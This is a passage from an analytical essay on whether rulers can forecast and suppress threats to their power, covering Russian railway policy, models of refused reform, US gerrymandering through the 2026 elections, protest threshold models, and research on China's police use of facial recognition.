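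Nicholas turned down Gerstner's terms but let him build a short line from the capital to the palace at Tsarskoe Selo, which opened in October 1837. He then sent two engineers to study railways in the United States. They returned in favour of railways, but most of his ministers still opposed a line between St Petersburg and Moscow. Nicholas overruled them on 1 February 1842. J. N. Westwood, reviewing Richard Haywood's *The Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia* (1969), considers many of the objections reasonable. Russia had an excellent canal system and very little private capital, and supporters could only forecast benefits that would build up over time.

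So the railways are weaker evidence for the theory than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest. Francis may have delayed steam railways for about five years because he feared they would lead to political change. Nicholas took seven years to approve a major line, mostly because his advisers forecast that it would lose money. But at the end of his reign Russia still had only a little over 1,000 kilometres of track, about 1.5 percent of the world's total. He also left serfdom in place. Fear of political change may explain his government's attitude to factories, schools and serfdom better than it explains the slow growth of the railways.

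### The Crimean War

Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–56 on its own territory to Britain, France and their allies. It had no railway south of Moscow to carry troops and supplies to the front, although Gerstner had proposed a branch towards the Black Sea twenty years earlier. Kankrin had been right that railways were expensive, but he had badly underestimated how much Russia would need them in a war.

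Nicholas died during the war. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that his successor, Alexander II, saw that Russia's backwardness left it open to attack. He began a large railway-building programme, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. The Great Russian Railway Company, founded in 1857, was a private firm with heavy subsidies and state-guaranteed bonds, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto. Foreign investors provided much of the capital for Russia's railways, although Kankrin had tried to avoid foreign borrowing.

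Japan's rulers changed course under similar pressure. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had governed since 1603, almost prohibited overseas trade. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as a deliberate attempt to preserve the regime. An American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, and the regime fell fifteen years later. Either side in the fighting that ended it would probably have modernised the country. The shoguns had kept power for 265 years, much longer than any railway ban lasted, but their policy left them unable to resist a foreign fleet.

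An emperor who thought only about how revolutionaries might use railways would have missed that they could also protect a monarchy. In 1849 Russia used its new line from Warsaw to the Austrian frontier to carry troops sent to help Austria put down the Hungarian uprising.

Acemoglu and Robinson say that later events confirmed the Russian elite's fears, because industrialisation brought unrest in the cities and then the revolution of 1905. But that revolution came half a century after the Crimean War, while Russia was losing another war, against Japan. Vienna had a revolution in 1848, when Austria had little industry, while Britain, the most industrial country in the world, had no revolution that year. Even a ruler who correctly predicts that industry will bring unrest also needs to predict how much unrest there would be without it.

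### Refusing a reform that the ruler would like

Acemoglu later generalised this kind of reasoning with the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, society can adopt any of several arrangements. Each one determines how well off everyone is and which groups have enough power to replace it. An arrangement is stable if no group with the power to replace it would prefer another stable arrangement. If people care enough about the future and their preferences don't form a cycle, society always ends up in a stable arrangement.

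Suppose a king with absolute power could grant a parliament and become a constitutional monarch. He would prefer this, because merchants would invest more if a parliament protected their property. But the merchants would control the parliament and use it to introduce full democracy, which the king likes least. Democracy would then last, because the people who rule under it want to keep it. The king therefore refuses to grant a parliament, even though he and the merchants would both be better off under a constitutional monarchy than they are now.

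If the king could veto any later change, the constitutional monarchy would be stable and he would agree to it. A ruler with more power to block democracy may therefore be more willing to grant a parliament. An impatient king might also grant one, to enjoy a few good years before democracy arrived.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the forecast. A ruler gets 1 a year under the old order and 2 a year after a reform. With probability q, the reform hands power to others after one year, and the ruler gets nothing from then on. The ruler values each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's. Keeping the old order is worth

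1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

and reforming is worth

2 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 20 = 20 − 18q

The ruler refuses to reform if q is above 10/18, or about 0.56. A ruler with a vague estimate of 0.5 will reform, but one who knows that q is 1 will refuse. If the ruler knows that q is 0, he can reform safely.

Less patient rulers accept more risk. At a discount factor of 0.6, the ruler refuses reform only if q is above about 0.83, and below 0.5 he reforms even if he is certain to lose power. A ruler is more cautious when he has more to lose. Suppose he also collects 3 a year from estates worked by serfs for as long as he stays in power, whether or not he reforms. At a discount factor of 0.9, refusing is then worth 40 and reforming is worth 50 − 45q, so he refuses once q passes about 0.22. Acemoglu and Robinson's own model gives a similar result, and they suggest that income from serf estates is one reason Russian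 and Austrian landowners were so cautious.

### When better forecasts lead to more reform

Whether better forecasts block or permit reforms depends on what rulers would have done without the forecasts. Suppose 100 rulers are each considering a different reform. Half the reforms would certainly make the ruler lose power, and the other half are safe. If nobody can tell which reforms are safe, every ruler puts q, the chance of losing power, at 0.5 and reforms, and fifty lose power. With perfect forecasts, the fifty rulers with dangerous reforms refuse them, the other fifty reform, and none lose power. The average value to a ruler rises from 11 to 15.

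Now suppose that 70 of the 100 reforms are dangerous. Without forecasts, every ruler refuses, because reforming is worth only 7.4 on average, while refusing is worth 10. With perfect forecasts, the 30 rulers with safe reforms go ahead, and the average value rises to 13. The forecasts let 30 countries modernise under the same rulers, though they don't help any ruler keep power, since none would have fallen without them.

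Better forecasts can also make a reform less dangerous for the ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a ruler who knows which regions are rebellious and sends the army there. A new technology changes which regions are rebellious, and the ruler no longer knows where to send troops. Suppose two regions out of ten are always dangerous. A ruler who knows which two can concentrate troops there and keep the chance of a successful revolt in each at 1 percent, or about 2 percent overall. A ruler who doesn't know has to spread the troops over all ten, and the chance in each dangerous region might be 10 percent, or 19 percent overall. A ruler who could predict where the new trouble would be could reform and keep the risk at about 2 percent.

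These examples assume that the ruler's forecasts are honest as well as accurate. In practice, the forecasts would often come from ministers and landowners who stand to lose from the reform and so have a reason to exaggerate q.

### Could the losers be paid?

If a reform makes a country richer, the winners should be able to pay the ruler to accept it. In the example, a ruler certain to lose power after one year would still agree in return for a pension of about 0.89 a year, because 2 + 9 × 0.89 is about 10.

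Governments can make such deals with people who lose only money. Before Rothschild's charter was granted, the parties negotiated over compensation for the postal service and postmasters, who would lose business to the trains. The government would remain in power to enforce any agreement. But once a ruler has given up power, nobody can make the new government keep paying. If the ruler expects it to pay only half of what it promises, the promised pension has to double to about 1.78 a year, which is nearly as much as the ruler would have received by staying in office after the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that there is no credible way to compensate rulers after they have lost power. Better prediction doesn't help if it shows that the new government will break its promise.

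People who lose from reform can trust a promise more if they keep enough power to enforce it. Britain's landowners gave up control gradually, and the House of Lords protected their interests until the early twentieth century. In the German Empire, Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in the upper chamber, enough for its conservative elite to block most national laws, and landowners got tariffs on imported food. These arrangements made industrialisation acceptable to people who might otherwise have resisted it, but they did so by keeping part of the old order in place.

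### When outside rivals punish stagnation

Refusing reform is riskier for a ruler with stronger neighbours. Suppose that a ruler who keeps the old order has a 10 percent chance each year of losing power to an invader, and that reform removes this danger. The old order is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3

instead of 10, and the ruler reforms unless q is above about 0.82. If the yearly chance of invasion is above about 44 percent, the ruler reforms even when certain to lose power as a result. A ruler who refuses anyway and faces the 10 percent risk has only about a one in three chance of lasting ten years.

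This pressure works only if the ruler sees the threat in time. Nicholas ordered the Moscow line in 1842 and it opened in 1851, so a government that waits for war before it starts building will probably be too late. Russia changed course only after a defeat, but its monarchy lasted another sixty years, so an outside rival can force a reform without bringing down the regime.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a more advanced enemy also makes a ruler less likely to block reform. If all the neighbouring countries refused the same reforms, none would fall behind. A dominant power that had removed all outside competition could refuse reforms without fear of invasion.

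## Electoral maps drawn from predicted votes

Governing parties in the United States have to win elections, but in much of the country they also decide which voters go into which district. Each member of the House of Representatives represents one district, as do most state legislators, and most state legislatures redraw the districts after the national census every ten years. Drawing districts to favour one party is called gerrymandering, and it relies on forecasts of how people will vote.

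Mapmakers pack many of the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by huge margins. They spread the rest across districts where it narrowly loses.

### How mapmakers forecast a district

A mapmaker starts with past election results from each precinct, the small area served by one polling place. Votes for president or governor are especially useful because voters across the state chose between the same candidates. The mapmaker combines results from several elections to estimate each party's share of the vote in each precinct, and may adjust the estimate using census data on age and race, which help predict who will turn out.

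Software adds up these shares as the mapmaker moves a line and immediately shows the expected result in each new district. The mapmaker can then shift the predicted vote by a few points everywhere to see how many seats the party would keep in a bad year. Programs can also generate thousands of possible maps to show how many seats the party could hope to win.

Predicting election results under a new map is an unusually easy conditional forecast, because moving a district line changes which votes are counted together but not how most people vote. The party drawing the map can also act on the forecast, because its own legislators pass the map into law.

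### Seats against safety

Suppose a state has ten districts of 100 voters, and 480 of the 1,000 voters support a party. The state's mapmakers could put 54 supporters in each of seven districts and 34 in each of the other three. The party would then win seven of the ten seats with 48 percent of the vote. But if five of its supporters in each district switched to the other side, it would have only 49 in each of those seven districts and lose them all.

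The mapmakers could instead put 58 supporters in each of six districts and 33 in each of the other four. The party would win one seat fewer, but after the same swing it would still have 53 supporters in each of the six districts and hold all six seats.

The number of seats the party should aim for depends on how wrong its forecast might be. The table assumes that 51 votes win a district and that the mapmakers can't get the party's support below 33 votes in any district.

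| Largest swing to guard against | Supporters needed per district | Seats the party can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 8 |
| 3 points | 54 | 7 |
| 7 points | 58 | 6 |
| 12 points | 63 | 5 |

A party with perfect forecasts could hold eight seats with 48 percent of the vote. If its forecasts might be wrong by twelve points, it could be sure of only five.

The party's risk also depends on whether the forecast is wrong in every district at once. Suppose the party's vote typically differs from the forecast by about four points, so that it has a 16 percent chance of losing any district where it expects 54 percent. If the errors in different districts are independent, the party will lose about one of its seven seats on average, and its chance of losing all seven is about 1 in 400,000. If the error is the same in every district, the chance of losing all seven is 16 percent. Better precinct data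 can reduce the local errors, but they are little help in predicting the national mood several years later.

### Wisconsin from 2011 to 2026

Wisconsin Republicans won the governorship and both houses of the legislature in 2010, then redrew the state's districts. Their aides drew the maps, and a consultant, the political scientist Keith Gaddie, used a statistical model to estimate how many of the 99 seats in the Assembly, the lower house, Republicans would win at different levels of support. A federal court later examined the records and found that Republicans could expect to keep a majority with 48 percent of the vote, while Democrats would need about 54 percent to win one.

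The drafters expected Republicans to win 59 Assembly seats. In 2012 Republicans won 60, with 48.6 percent of the Assembly vote. In many districts only one party runs a candidate, so the table uses the Republican share of the two-party vote for president or governor instead of the Assembly vote.

| Election | Republican share statewide | Republican Assembly seats | Map in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 46.5% | 60 | 2011 |
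| 2014 | 52.9% | 63 | 2011 |
| 2016 | 50.4% | 64 | 2011 |
| 2018 | 49.4% | 63 | 2011 |
| 2020 | 49.7% | 61 | 2011 |
| 2022 | 48.3% | 64 | 2022 |
| 2024 | 50.4% | 54 | 2024 |
| 2026 | Below 50% | 46 | 2024 |

In 2018 Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot in Wisconsin, but Republicans lost only one Assembly seat. The forecast held up partly because the Republican vote share stayed within a range of about six points for a decade.

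Democratic voters challenged the map in federal court in 2015, using a new measure called the efficiency gap. It counts a vote as wasted if it goes to a losing candidate, or to a winner who already has the half needed to win. The gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes. In the ten-district example with seven seats at 54 percent, the favoured party wastes 130 votes and its opponents waste 370, so the gap is 240 out of 1,000, or 24 percent. If turnout is equal everywhere, the same figure comes from the party's share of seats, S, and its share of votes, V:

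(S − 0.5) − 2 × (V − 0.5) = 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24

Wisconsin's gap was about 13 percent in 2012 and 10 percent in 2014, favouring Republicans both times. A panel of three federal judges struck down the map in 2016 by two votes to one. In 2018 the US Supreme Court sent the case back because the voters had not shown that the map harmed them in their own districts. A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the Court ruled by five votes to four that federal courts could not hear complaints that a map was unfair to a party. *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* (2022) points out that state courts could still hear them under their own constitutions.

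Republicans also renewed their advantage after the 2020 census, although the governor was by then a Democrat, Tony Evers, who vetoed their new maps. The state Supreme Court, which had a conservative majority, decided to change the 2011 maps as little as possible and chose a version that Evers had proposed. The US Supreme Court rejected that version because of how it used race, and the state court then adopted the legislature's maps.

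The mapmakers had not controlled statewide elections. Wisconsin voters can't propose laws by petition, as voters in some other states can, but they do elect the state's Supreme Court. In April 2023 Janet Protasiewicz, a judge who had called the maps rigged, won a seat by eleven points and gave liberals a four-to-three majority. That December the court struck down the maps because the state constitution requires each district to be a single connected piece of territory, and at least 50 of the 99 Assembly districts had detached fragments. The court did not rule on whether the maps were unfair to Democrats.

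Republican legislators accepted maps drawn by Evers in February 2024 because the court was ready to impose new ones if the legislature passed none. Democrats gained ten Assembly seats and four state Senate seats that year, according to Siewert's *Wisconsin Democrats flip the Legislature in electoral trifecta*, but Republicans kept both houses. In November 2026 Democrats won the Assembly by 53 seats to 46 and the Senate by 18 to 15. WUWM's *Democrats flip Wisconsin Legislature, setting up single-party control* (2026) attributes these wins to a national wave and, in part, the new districts.

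Republicans therefore won six Assembly elections in a row under maps they had drawn, and voters never ended that run directly. It is unclear whether the Republican majority would have survived the 2026 wave under the old maps.

### Testing a map against thousands of others

A party can win a larger share of seats than of votes without any gerrymandering. Wisconsin's Democrats are concentrated in Milwaukee and Madison, so even a mapmaker who ignored politics would put many of them in the same districts. In 2013 the political scientists Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden used computer-drawn maps to show that such clustering favoured Republicans in many states.

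To separate geography from intent, researchers compare the real map with many simulated ones. One common method starts with a legal map, merges two neighbouring districts, splits the merged area at random into two new districts with equal populations, and repeats this many thousands of times. *The Geography and Election Outcome (GEO) Metric* (2021) applies this method to maps from North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Colorado. Researchers then use the votes from a past election to count the seats each party would have won under every simulated map. Clustered voters affect the simulated maps too, so clustering alone can't explain why a real map gives one party more seats than nearly all the simulated ones.

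*Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin* (Mattingly 2017) compared Wisconsin's 2011 Assembly map with 19,184 simulated maps and found that it was more biased towards Republicans than over 99 percent of them. A larger set of 84,500 maps gave the same results. The bias was greatest when Democrats won more than about half the vote, so the map protected Republican control in the elections where most of the simulated maps would have given Democrats a majority.

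One weakness of this approach is that nobody can be sure the simulated maps are a fair sample of all the legal ones. *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map* (2017) uses a test that avoids the problem. It starts from the real map and makes a long series of small random changes. If the real map is among the most biased fraction ε of all the maps along the way, the chance of that happening to a map picked at random from the legal ones is at most

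√(2ε)

If ε is one in ten million, for example, the chance is at most about 0.0004. For the Wisconsin map, the researchers reported a chance between 0.0002 and 0.0008, depending on their assumptions.

Simulations can also test whether a map's bias comes from protecting incumbents, which many states allow. Republicans held 13 of 18 seats under Pennsylvania's congressional map. When voters challenged it, Chen drew 500 maps that ignored where incumbents lived and 500 that protected nearly all of them. None of the 1,000 gave Republicans 13 seats. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down the challenged map in 2018.

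Incumbents can also win their party votes that a new candidate would not. In 2024 Republicans won five Wisconsin Assembly districts that Kamala Harris carried, and they would have lost their majority without those seats. Two of the five members did not run again in 2026, and the other three lost. Brandon Scholz, a former director of the state Republican Party, says in Isthmus' *What next for Wisconsin's trifecta?* that anger at Donald Trump erased any advantage Republican incumbents had.

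Much of the bias cancels out nationally because both parties gerrymander. Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) used simulated maps to estimate that gerrymandering after the 2020 census gave Republicans only about two extra House seats on average. Geography and the rules for drawing districts gave Republicans a further advantage. But gerrymandering also made the House less responsive to changes in the national vote, so it protected incumbents of both parties even when it didn't affect which party won a majority.

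A single measure of gerrymandering can mislead. In the ten-district example, the efficiency gap is 24 percent in the party's favour before the five-point swing and 36 percent against it afterwards, even though the district lines are the same. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) notes that the number of seats won is straightforward to compare with a set of simulated maps, but the meaning of an unusual efficiency gap is less clear. Experts on opposite sides of a case may also simulate maps under different rules and reach different conclusions. *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* recommends open-source simulations as a check, since expert witnesses often work in a hurry and don't fully disclose their methods.

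Precinct results are public and some of the software is free, so a citizens' group can now test a map with much the same tools that a party uses to draw one. A mapmaker could also use the tests to look for a map that favours the party but doesn't stand out enough to lose in court. Evidence of bias helps only if a court or electorate can act on it. In North Carolina, where courts had often struck down Republican maps, the state Supreme Court's new Republican majority in effect legalised partisan gerrymandering in 2023, according to Ingram's *NC lawmakers drew maps heavily favoring Republicans*.

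### Dummymanders

The political scientists Bernard Grofman and Thomas Brunell coined the word "dummymander" in 2005 for a gerrymander that ends up helping the other party. They were describing southern states where Democrats had drawn the maps in the early 1990s and spread their voters too thinly, just as white southerners were moving to the Republicans. In North Carolina, Democrats won eight of the twelve House seats in 1992 but only four in 1994.

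Republicans took a similar risk in 2025. They held the House by a few seats, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps without waiting for the next census. Texas went first, redrawing five Democratic-held districts so that Trump would have carried each by at least ten points in 2024. Four of the five had Latino majorities. Trump had won about 46 percent of Latino voters nationally in 2024, up from 32 percent in 2020, and the plan depended on most of his Latino supporters voting Republican again.

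The courts mostly let Republicans go ahead with their maps. Federal judges blocked the Texas map in November 2025 after finding "substantial evidence" of racial gerrymandering (Los Angeles Times, *'Played with fire, got burned'*, 2025), but the Supreme Court allowed the state to use it. In April 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* sharply reduced federal protection for districts with Black majorities, which led several southern states to redraw their maps. California's voters approved a Democratic gerrymander in response to Texas, but the state Supreme Court struck down one in Virginia.

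By then the forecast behind the Texas map showed signs of being out of date. Wu and English (2025) reported in *More redistricting bad news for Republicans* that Trump's approval among Latinos in Texas had fallen from 44 to 32 percent between February and October. Democrats had also beaten Trump's 2024 margins by at least 13 points in five special elections for the House, and doing as well in Texas would win them three of the five targeted seats.

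The Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, estimated that the new maps could gain Republicans up to 15 seats nationwide, according to Shorman in *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats*. The table compares some of the hopes listed in Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* with the November 2026 results.

| State | Seats Republicans hoped to gain | Result |
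|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | Won one of the five and lost two others they had held |
| Florida | 4 | Democrats won all four |
| North Carolina | 1 | Missed it and fell from ten seats to three, before recounts |
| Alabama | 1 | The Democrat kept the seat |
| Tennessee | 1 | Won it by about 2,500 votes |

Republicans also hoped for two seats in Ohio, but the political scientist Charlie Hunt thinks the new map may have lost them seats instead. Mother Jones' *The GOP's mid-decade gerrymandering strategy was an epic fail* (2026) estimates that Republicans won at most three of the 15 seats they had redrawn.

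The Texas forecasts were wrong by much more than any reasonable safety margin. Trump had carried the new 9th district in Houston by 20 points, but a heavily outspent Democrat won it by 15, equivalent to about 17 in every hundred voters switching sides. In the 28th district, which Trump had won by 10 points, Henry Cuellar, a long-serving Democrat who usually ran ahead of his party, won by 36. The districts also shifted in the same direction, and a party can lose all its narrow seats at once when that happens.

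Adam Kincaid, who drew the Texas map, told Birenbaum for *How Texas Republicans' 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* (2026) that the map would have worked "if existing trends continued", and that the aim was to make the seats winnable under the right circumstances. On that view the map was a reasonable gamble, because Democrats already held most of the targeted seats and Republicans had little to lose.

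### Did the new maps backfire?

Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 2008. Even so, Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, calculates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. Much of the mockery of the redistricting confused missing a target with being worse off than before. In Texas, Democrats won about 53 percent of the vote but only 14 of the 38 seats, and seven Republicans won by less than five points. Most districts where Republicans had not spread their voters thin to gain seats stayed safe.

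North Carolina is the best candidate for a true dummymander. But according to Rakich's figures, quoted in RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026), Republicans would have won 10 of the 14 seats there if Democrats' winning margins had been five points smaller. That change would require only about 2.5 in every hundred voters to switch sides, so around seven seats depended on those voters. The same map could serve Republicans well in 2028.

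Some Republican gerrymanders that failed to pass might have backfired. *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida* (Hunt, 2026) cites a Cook Political Report analysis which found that Democrats might have won six of South Carolina's seven seats and eight of Indiana's nine under maps that state legislators rejected. Democrats won about two seats in each state under the existing maps.

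Comparisons like these usually treat people's votes as given, but the new maps may also have changed how people voted. Turnout in Montgomery County, Alabama, which has a Black majority and lies in one of the redrawn districts, rose from 36 percent in 2022 to 50 percent in 2026. Mother Jones cites early figures showing that turnout rose 21 percent in counties where 60 to 80 percent of residents are Black, compared with 9 percent in counties where fewer than 20 percent are. If anger about the maps caused much of that difference, Rakich's calculation overstates how much redistricting helped Republicans. But voters were also angry about the *Callais* ruling, fuel prices and a war with Iran, and turnout figures can't separate these motives.

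Imai predicted before the election that Republicans would do worse without the new maps. Imai also told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that gerrymandering reduces competition even when the party behind it loses seats. The current House map still leans Republican by about three points, according to The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*. Trump would have carried 234 of its districts in 2024, compared with 230 under the previous maps.

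Control of the maps is changing hands. The Downballot counts seven states where Republicans lost the ability to pass new maps next year and five where Democrats gained it. Maryland voters have made it easier for Democratic legislators to redraw the state's districts. Wisconsin Democrats won two more congressional seats under a map that favours Republicans, and The Downballot cites a report that Democrats are "almost certain" to redraw it.

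## Forecasting and suppressing protest in China

A governing party in the United States learns from each election how many people oppose it. The Chinese Communist Party holds no national election it could lose, so it needs other ways to learn how many people want it out of power and how many of them would protest. Its police have bought cameras, databases and facial recognition on a very large scale. That makes China the most useful present-day case for testing whether a government can use AI to predict opposition and stay in power.

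### Why revolts surprise rulers

In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure. Sixteen months later he went into exile. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) shows that revolutionaries were as badly informed as the governments they opposed. Early in 1917 Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution reached Russia, and the tsar fell within weeks. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the revolution.

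Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many of them there are. In his model, a person deciding which side to support in public weighs both how others will reward or punish the choice, which depends on how many people support each side, and the discomfort of professing something they don't believe.

Write x for how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S for the share of the public that the person expects to support it openly. In a simple version where the two considerations count equally and grow in proportion, the person joins the opposition once

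S ≥ 1 − x

Someone with an x of 0.9 therefore waits until 10 percent of the public has gone first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) called this share a person's threshold.

Imagine a town of ten people, each of whom will protest once a certain number of others are protesting.

| | Each person's threshold | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| After one person changes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

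At first two people have a threshold of 1, meaning each would join a single protester, but nobody will protest first. Then the police beat up the brother of one of these two, making that person angry enough to protest alone. The other one joins in, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are in the street. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, so a secret police force that measured the town's average discontent would have noticed almost no change. Afterwards everyone talks about grievances they used to hide, and the revolt seems to have been inevitable.

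Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, argue that standard threshold models exaggerate the importance of one person, because real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In one version of their model, someone with a threshold of 2 percent has a 45 percent chance of joining when only 1 percent are protesting, so a protest can get past a gap in thresholds that would otherwise have stopped it. In their simulations, a little randomness in each person's behaviour made the group's outcome easier to predict from how much its members wanted change. A ruler would still have to find out how much they wanted it, and people have good reason to hide that. Randomness can also start a protest where nobody was willing to go first, especially in a large group.

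A ruler can prevent the revolt without forecasting it by making protest more costly. If protesters expect an extra punishment worth d on the same scale, the condition becomes

S ≥ 1 − x + d/2

A punishment of 0.2 raises everyone's threshold by a tenth of the public, which is one person in the town. The angry brother now waits for somebody else to start, and nobody does. The police can deter him without knowing that he would have been the first, as long as people believe that protesters will be identified and punished. Facial recognition makes this easier to believe.

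### Forecasting which countries will become unstable

Some researchers have had more success by asking which countries are at risk, without trying to say what will set off a crisis. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, published its best-known model in 2010. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, tried to predict civil wars, mass killings by governments, and the collapse of states or democracies two years ahead. They tested many possible causes and kept four:

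- **Type of regime.** Partial democracies split into hostile factions had over thirty times the odds of instability that full autocracies had, other things being equal.
- **Infant mortality.** The odds were nearly seven times as high in a country with a fairly high rate (the 75th percentile) as in one with a fairly low rate (the 25th).
- **Conflict nearby.** The model counts whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts.
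- **Discrimination.** The odds were about twice as high where the state discriminated severely against a minority.

The model correctly classified about 80 percent of the cases used to build it. Goldstone and colleagues then imagined an analyst using it each year from 1995 to 2004, with only the data available at the time, to flag the riskiest fifth of countries.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
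|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The analyst would have caught 18 of the 21 crises (86 percent), but 233 of the 251 alarms (93 percent) would have been false. Crises began in only 1.7 percent of the cases, so even a modest error rate among stable countries produces far more false alarms than crises. Always predicting stability would have been right 98 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the model, but would have missed every crisis.

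The alarms were still informative. A country with an alarm was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one without, and some of the false alarms were probably just early. The researchers estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth became unstable within five years. This is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send staff, and to people who want to protect a democracy. Many of the events in the data were democracies that became authoritarian, and the model identifies the kind of factional politics that often comes first. The model gives a ruler little advantage over opponents, because it is published and they can use it too.

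The model would be even less useful to the Communist Party. It classes China as a full autocracy, which lowers the country's estimated risk, and it doesn't count a peaceful transition to democracy as instability. If Communist rule ended the way it did in most of eastern Europe, the model's forecast of stability would still count as correct.

The model has also become less accurate. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the same period Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings that began in 2010 broke out in autocracies, but they explain only part of the decline. Models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A ruler who relied on such a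 model would therefore have to keep identifying new causes.

More recent systems make finer predictions. VIEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths from armed conflict for each month up to three years ahead. Leading AI systems matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, which includes many questions about armed conflict. But most conflict deaths occur in wars already under way, which are easier to forecast than new ones. An average score over hundreds of questions is also little evidence of whether a system could predict the first large protest in a country with no recent unrest.

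### What facial recognition did to unrest

The best statistical evidence on China comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news stories. They matched these to government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

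The researchers first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more surveillance technology. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

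Unrest and purchases could rise together for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting in several parts of China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in. The storm is unlikely to affect how much software the city's police buy three months later, except through its effect on the protest. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measurements for combinations that predicted local unrest on such days. Unrest predicted by the weather was also followed by more purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate depends on how the procedure randomly splits the data, and the median over 100 different splits was 0.24.

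The effect of these purchases on unrest is harder to establish. Police buy most where there is most trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and cameras, but cameras alone had no clear effect.

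This is good evidence that the technology had an effect, but weak evidence about how large it was. The margin of error on the first estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought a lot may have tightened control in other ways. The researchers found no comparable effect from AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, and neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the result, but they could not check everything a local government might do after a protest. The event counts also depend on news reports, although Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and the results were similar for protests, demands and threats.

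Beraja and colleagues call AI a technology of prediction and say it could be used to identify people who are likely to take part in unrest. Their results support a more limited use. Facial-recognition software predicts which name belongs to a face, which is a different task from predicting what a crowd will do next month. The timing of the purchases also suggests that police were not acting on forecasts. They bought only slightly more than usual just before unrest and much more in the quarter after it, although they would have had reason to buy earlier if they had seen the unrest coming. The evidence fits police having learned to identify protesters and so discouraged people from protesting, as in the ten-person town with higher thresholds.

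The unrest data cover seven years, so nobody has observed this effect for longer. The study also doesn't track whether individual purchases become less effective as protesters learn to cover their faces or leave their phones at home. The researchers say they are not attributing China's political stability mainly to AI.

### How police contracts helped the companies

Francis I and Nicholas I had reason to fear technologies that might strengthen their opponents. Facial recognition strengthens the police, so a government worried about losing power has a reason to pay for it. The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines how this spending affected the companies.

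Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture just after a quarter of above-average unrest. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, or roughly 49 percent more. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that the contracts gave companies access to large amounts of government data, which they could use to train software for other buyers. Companies with these contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in similar places. Few companies exported, so this roughly tripled the likelihood.

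The researchers found no sign that other AI companies lost out. They therefore describe a loop in which the government buys AI to control unrest, its purchases improve the technology, and the better technology gives it more control. This is the closest thing in the historical evidence to MacAskill's "escape velocity", in which a regime uses each period of safety to make itself safer in the next.

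But the study measured the links in the loop separately over a few years, and did not show that the government's chance of losing power fell from one round to the next. The loop may also slow itself down, because the police purchases in the study came in response to unrest. If facial recognition stopped the protests, local police would have less reason to buy more of it, and the companies would depend on commercial customers and foreign governments to pay for further improvements.

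### The police platform in Xinjiang

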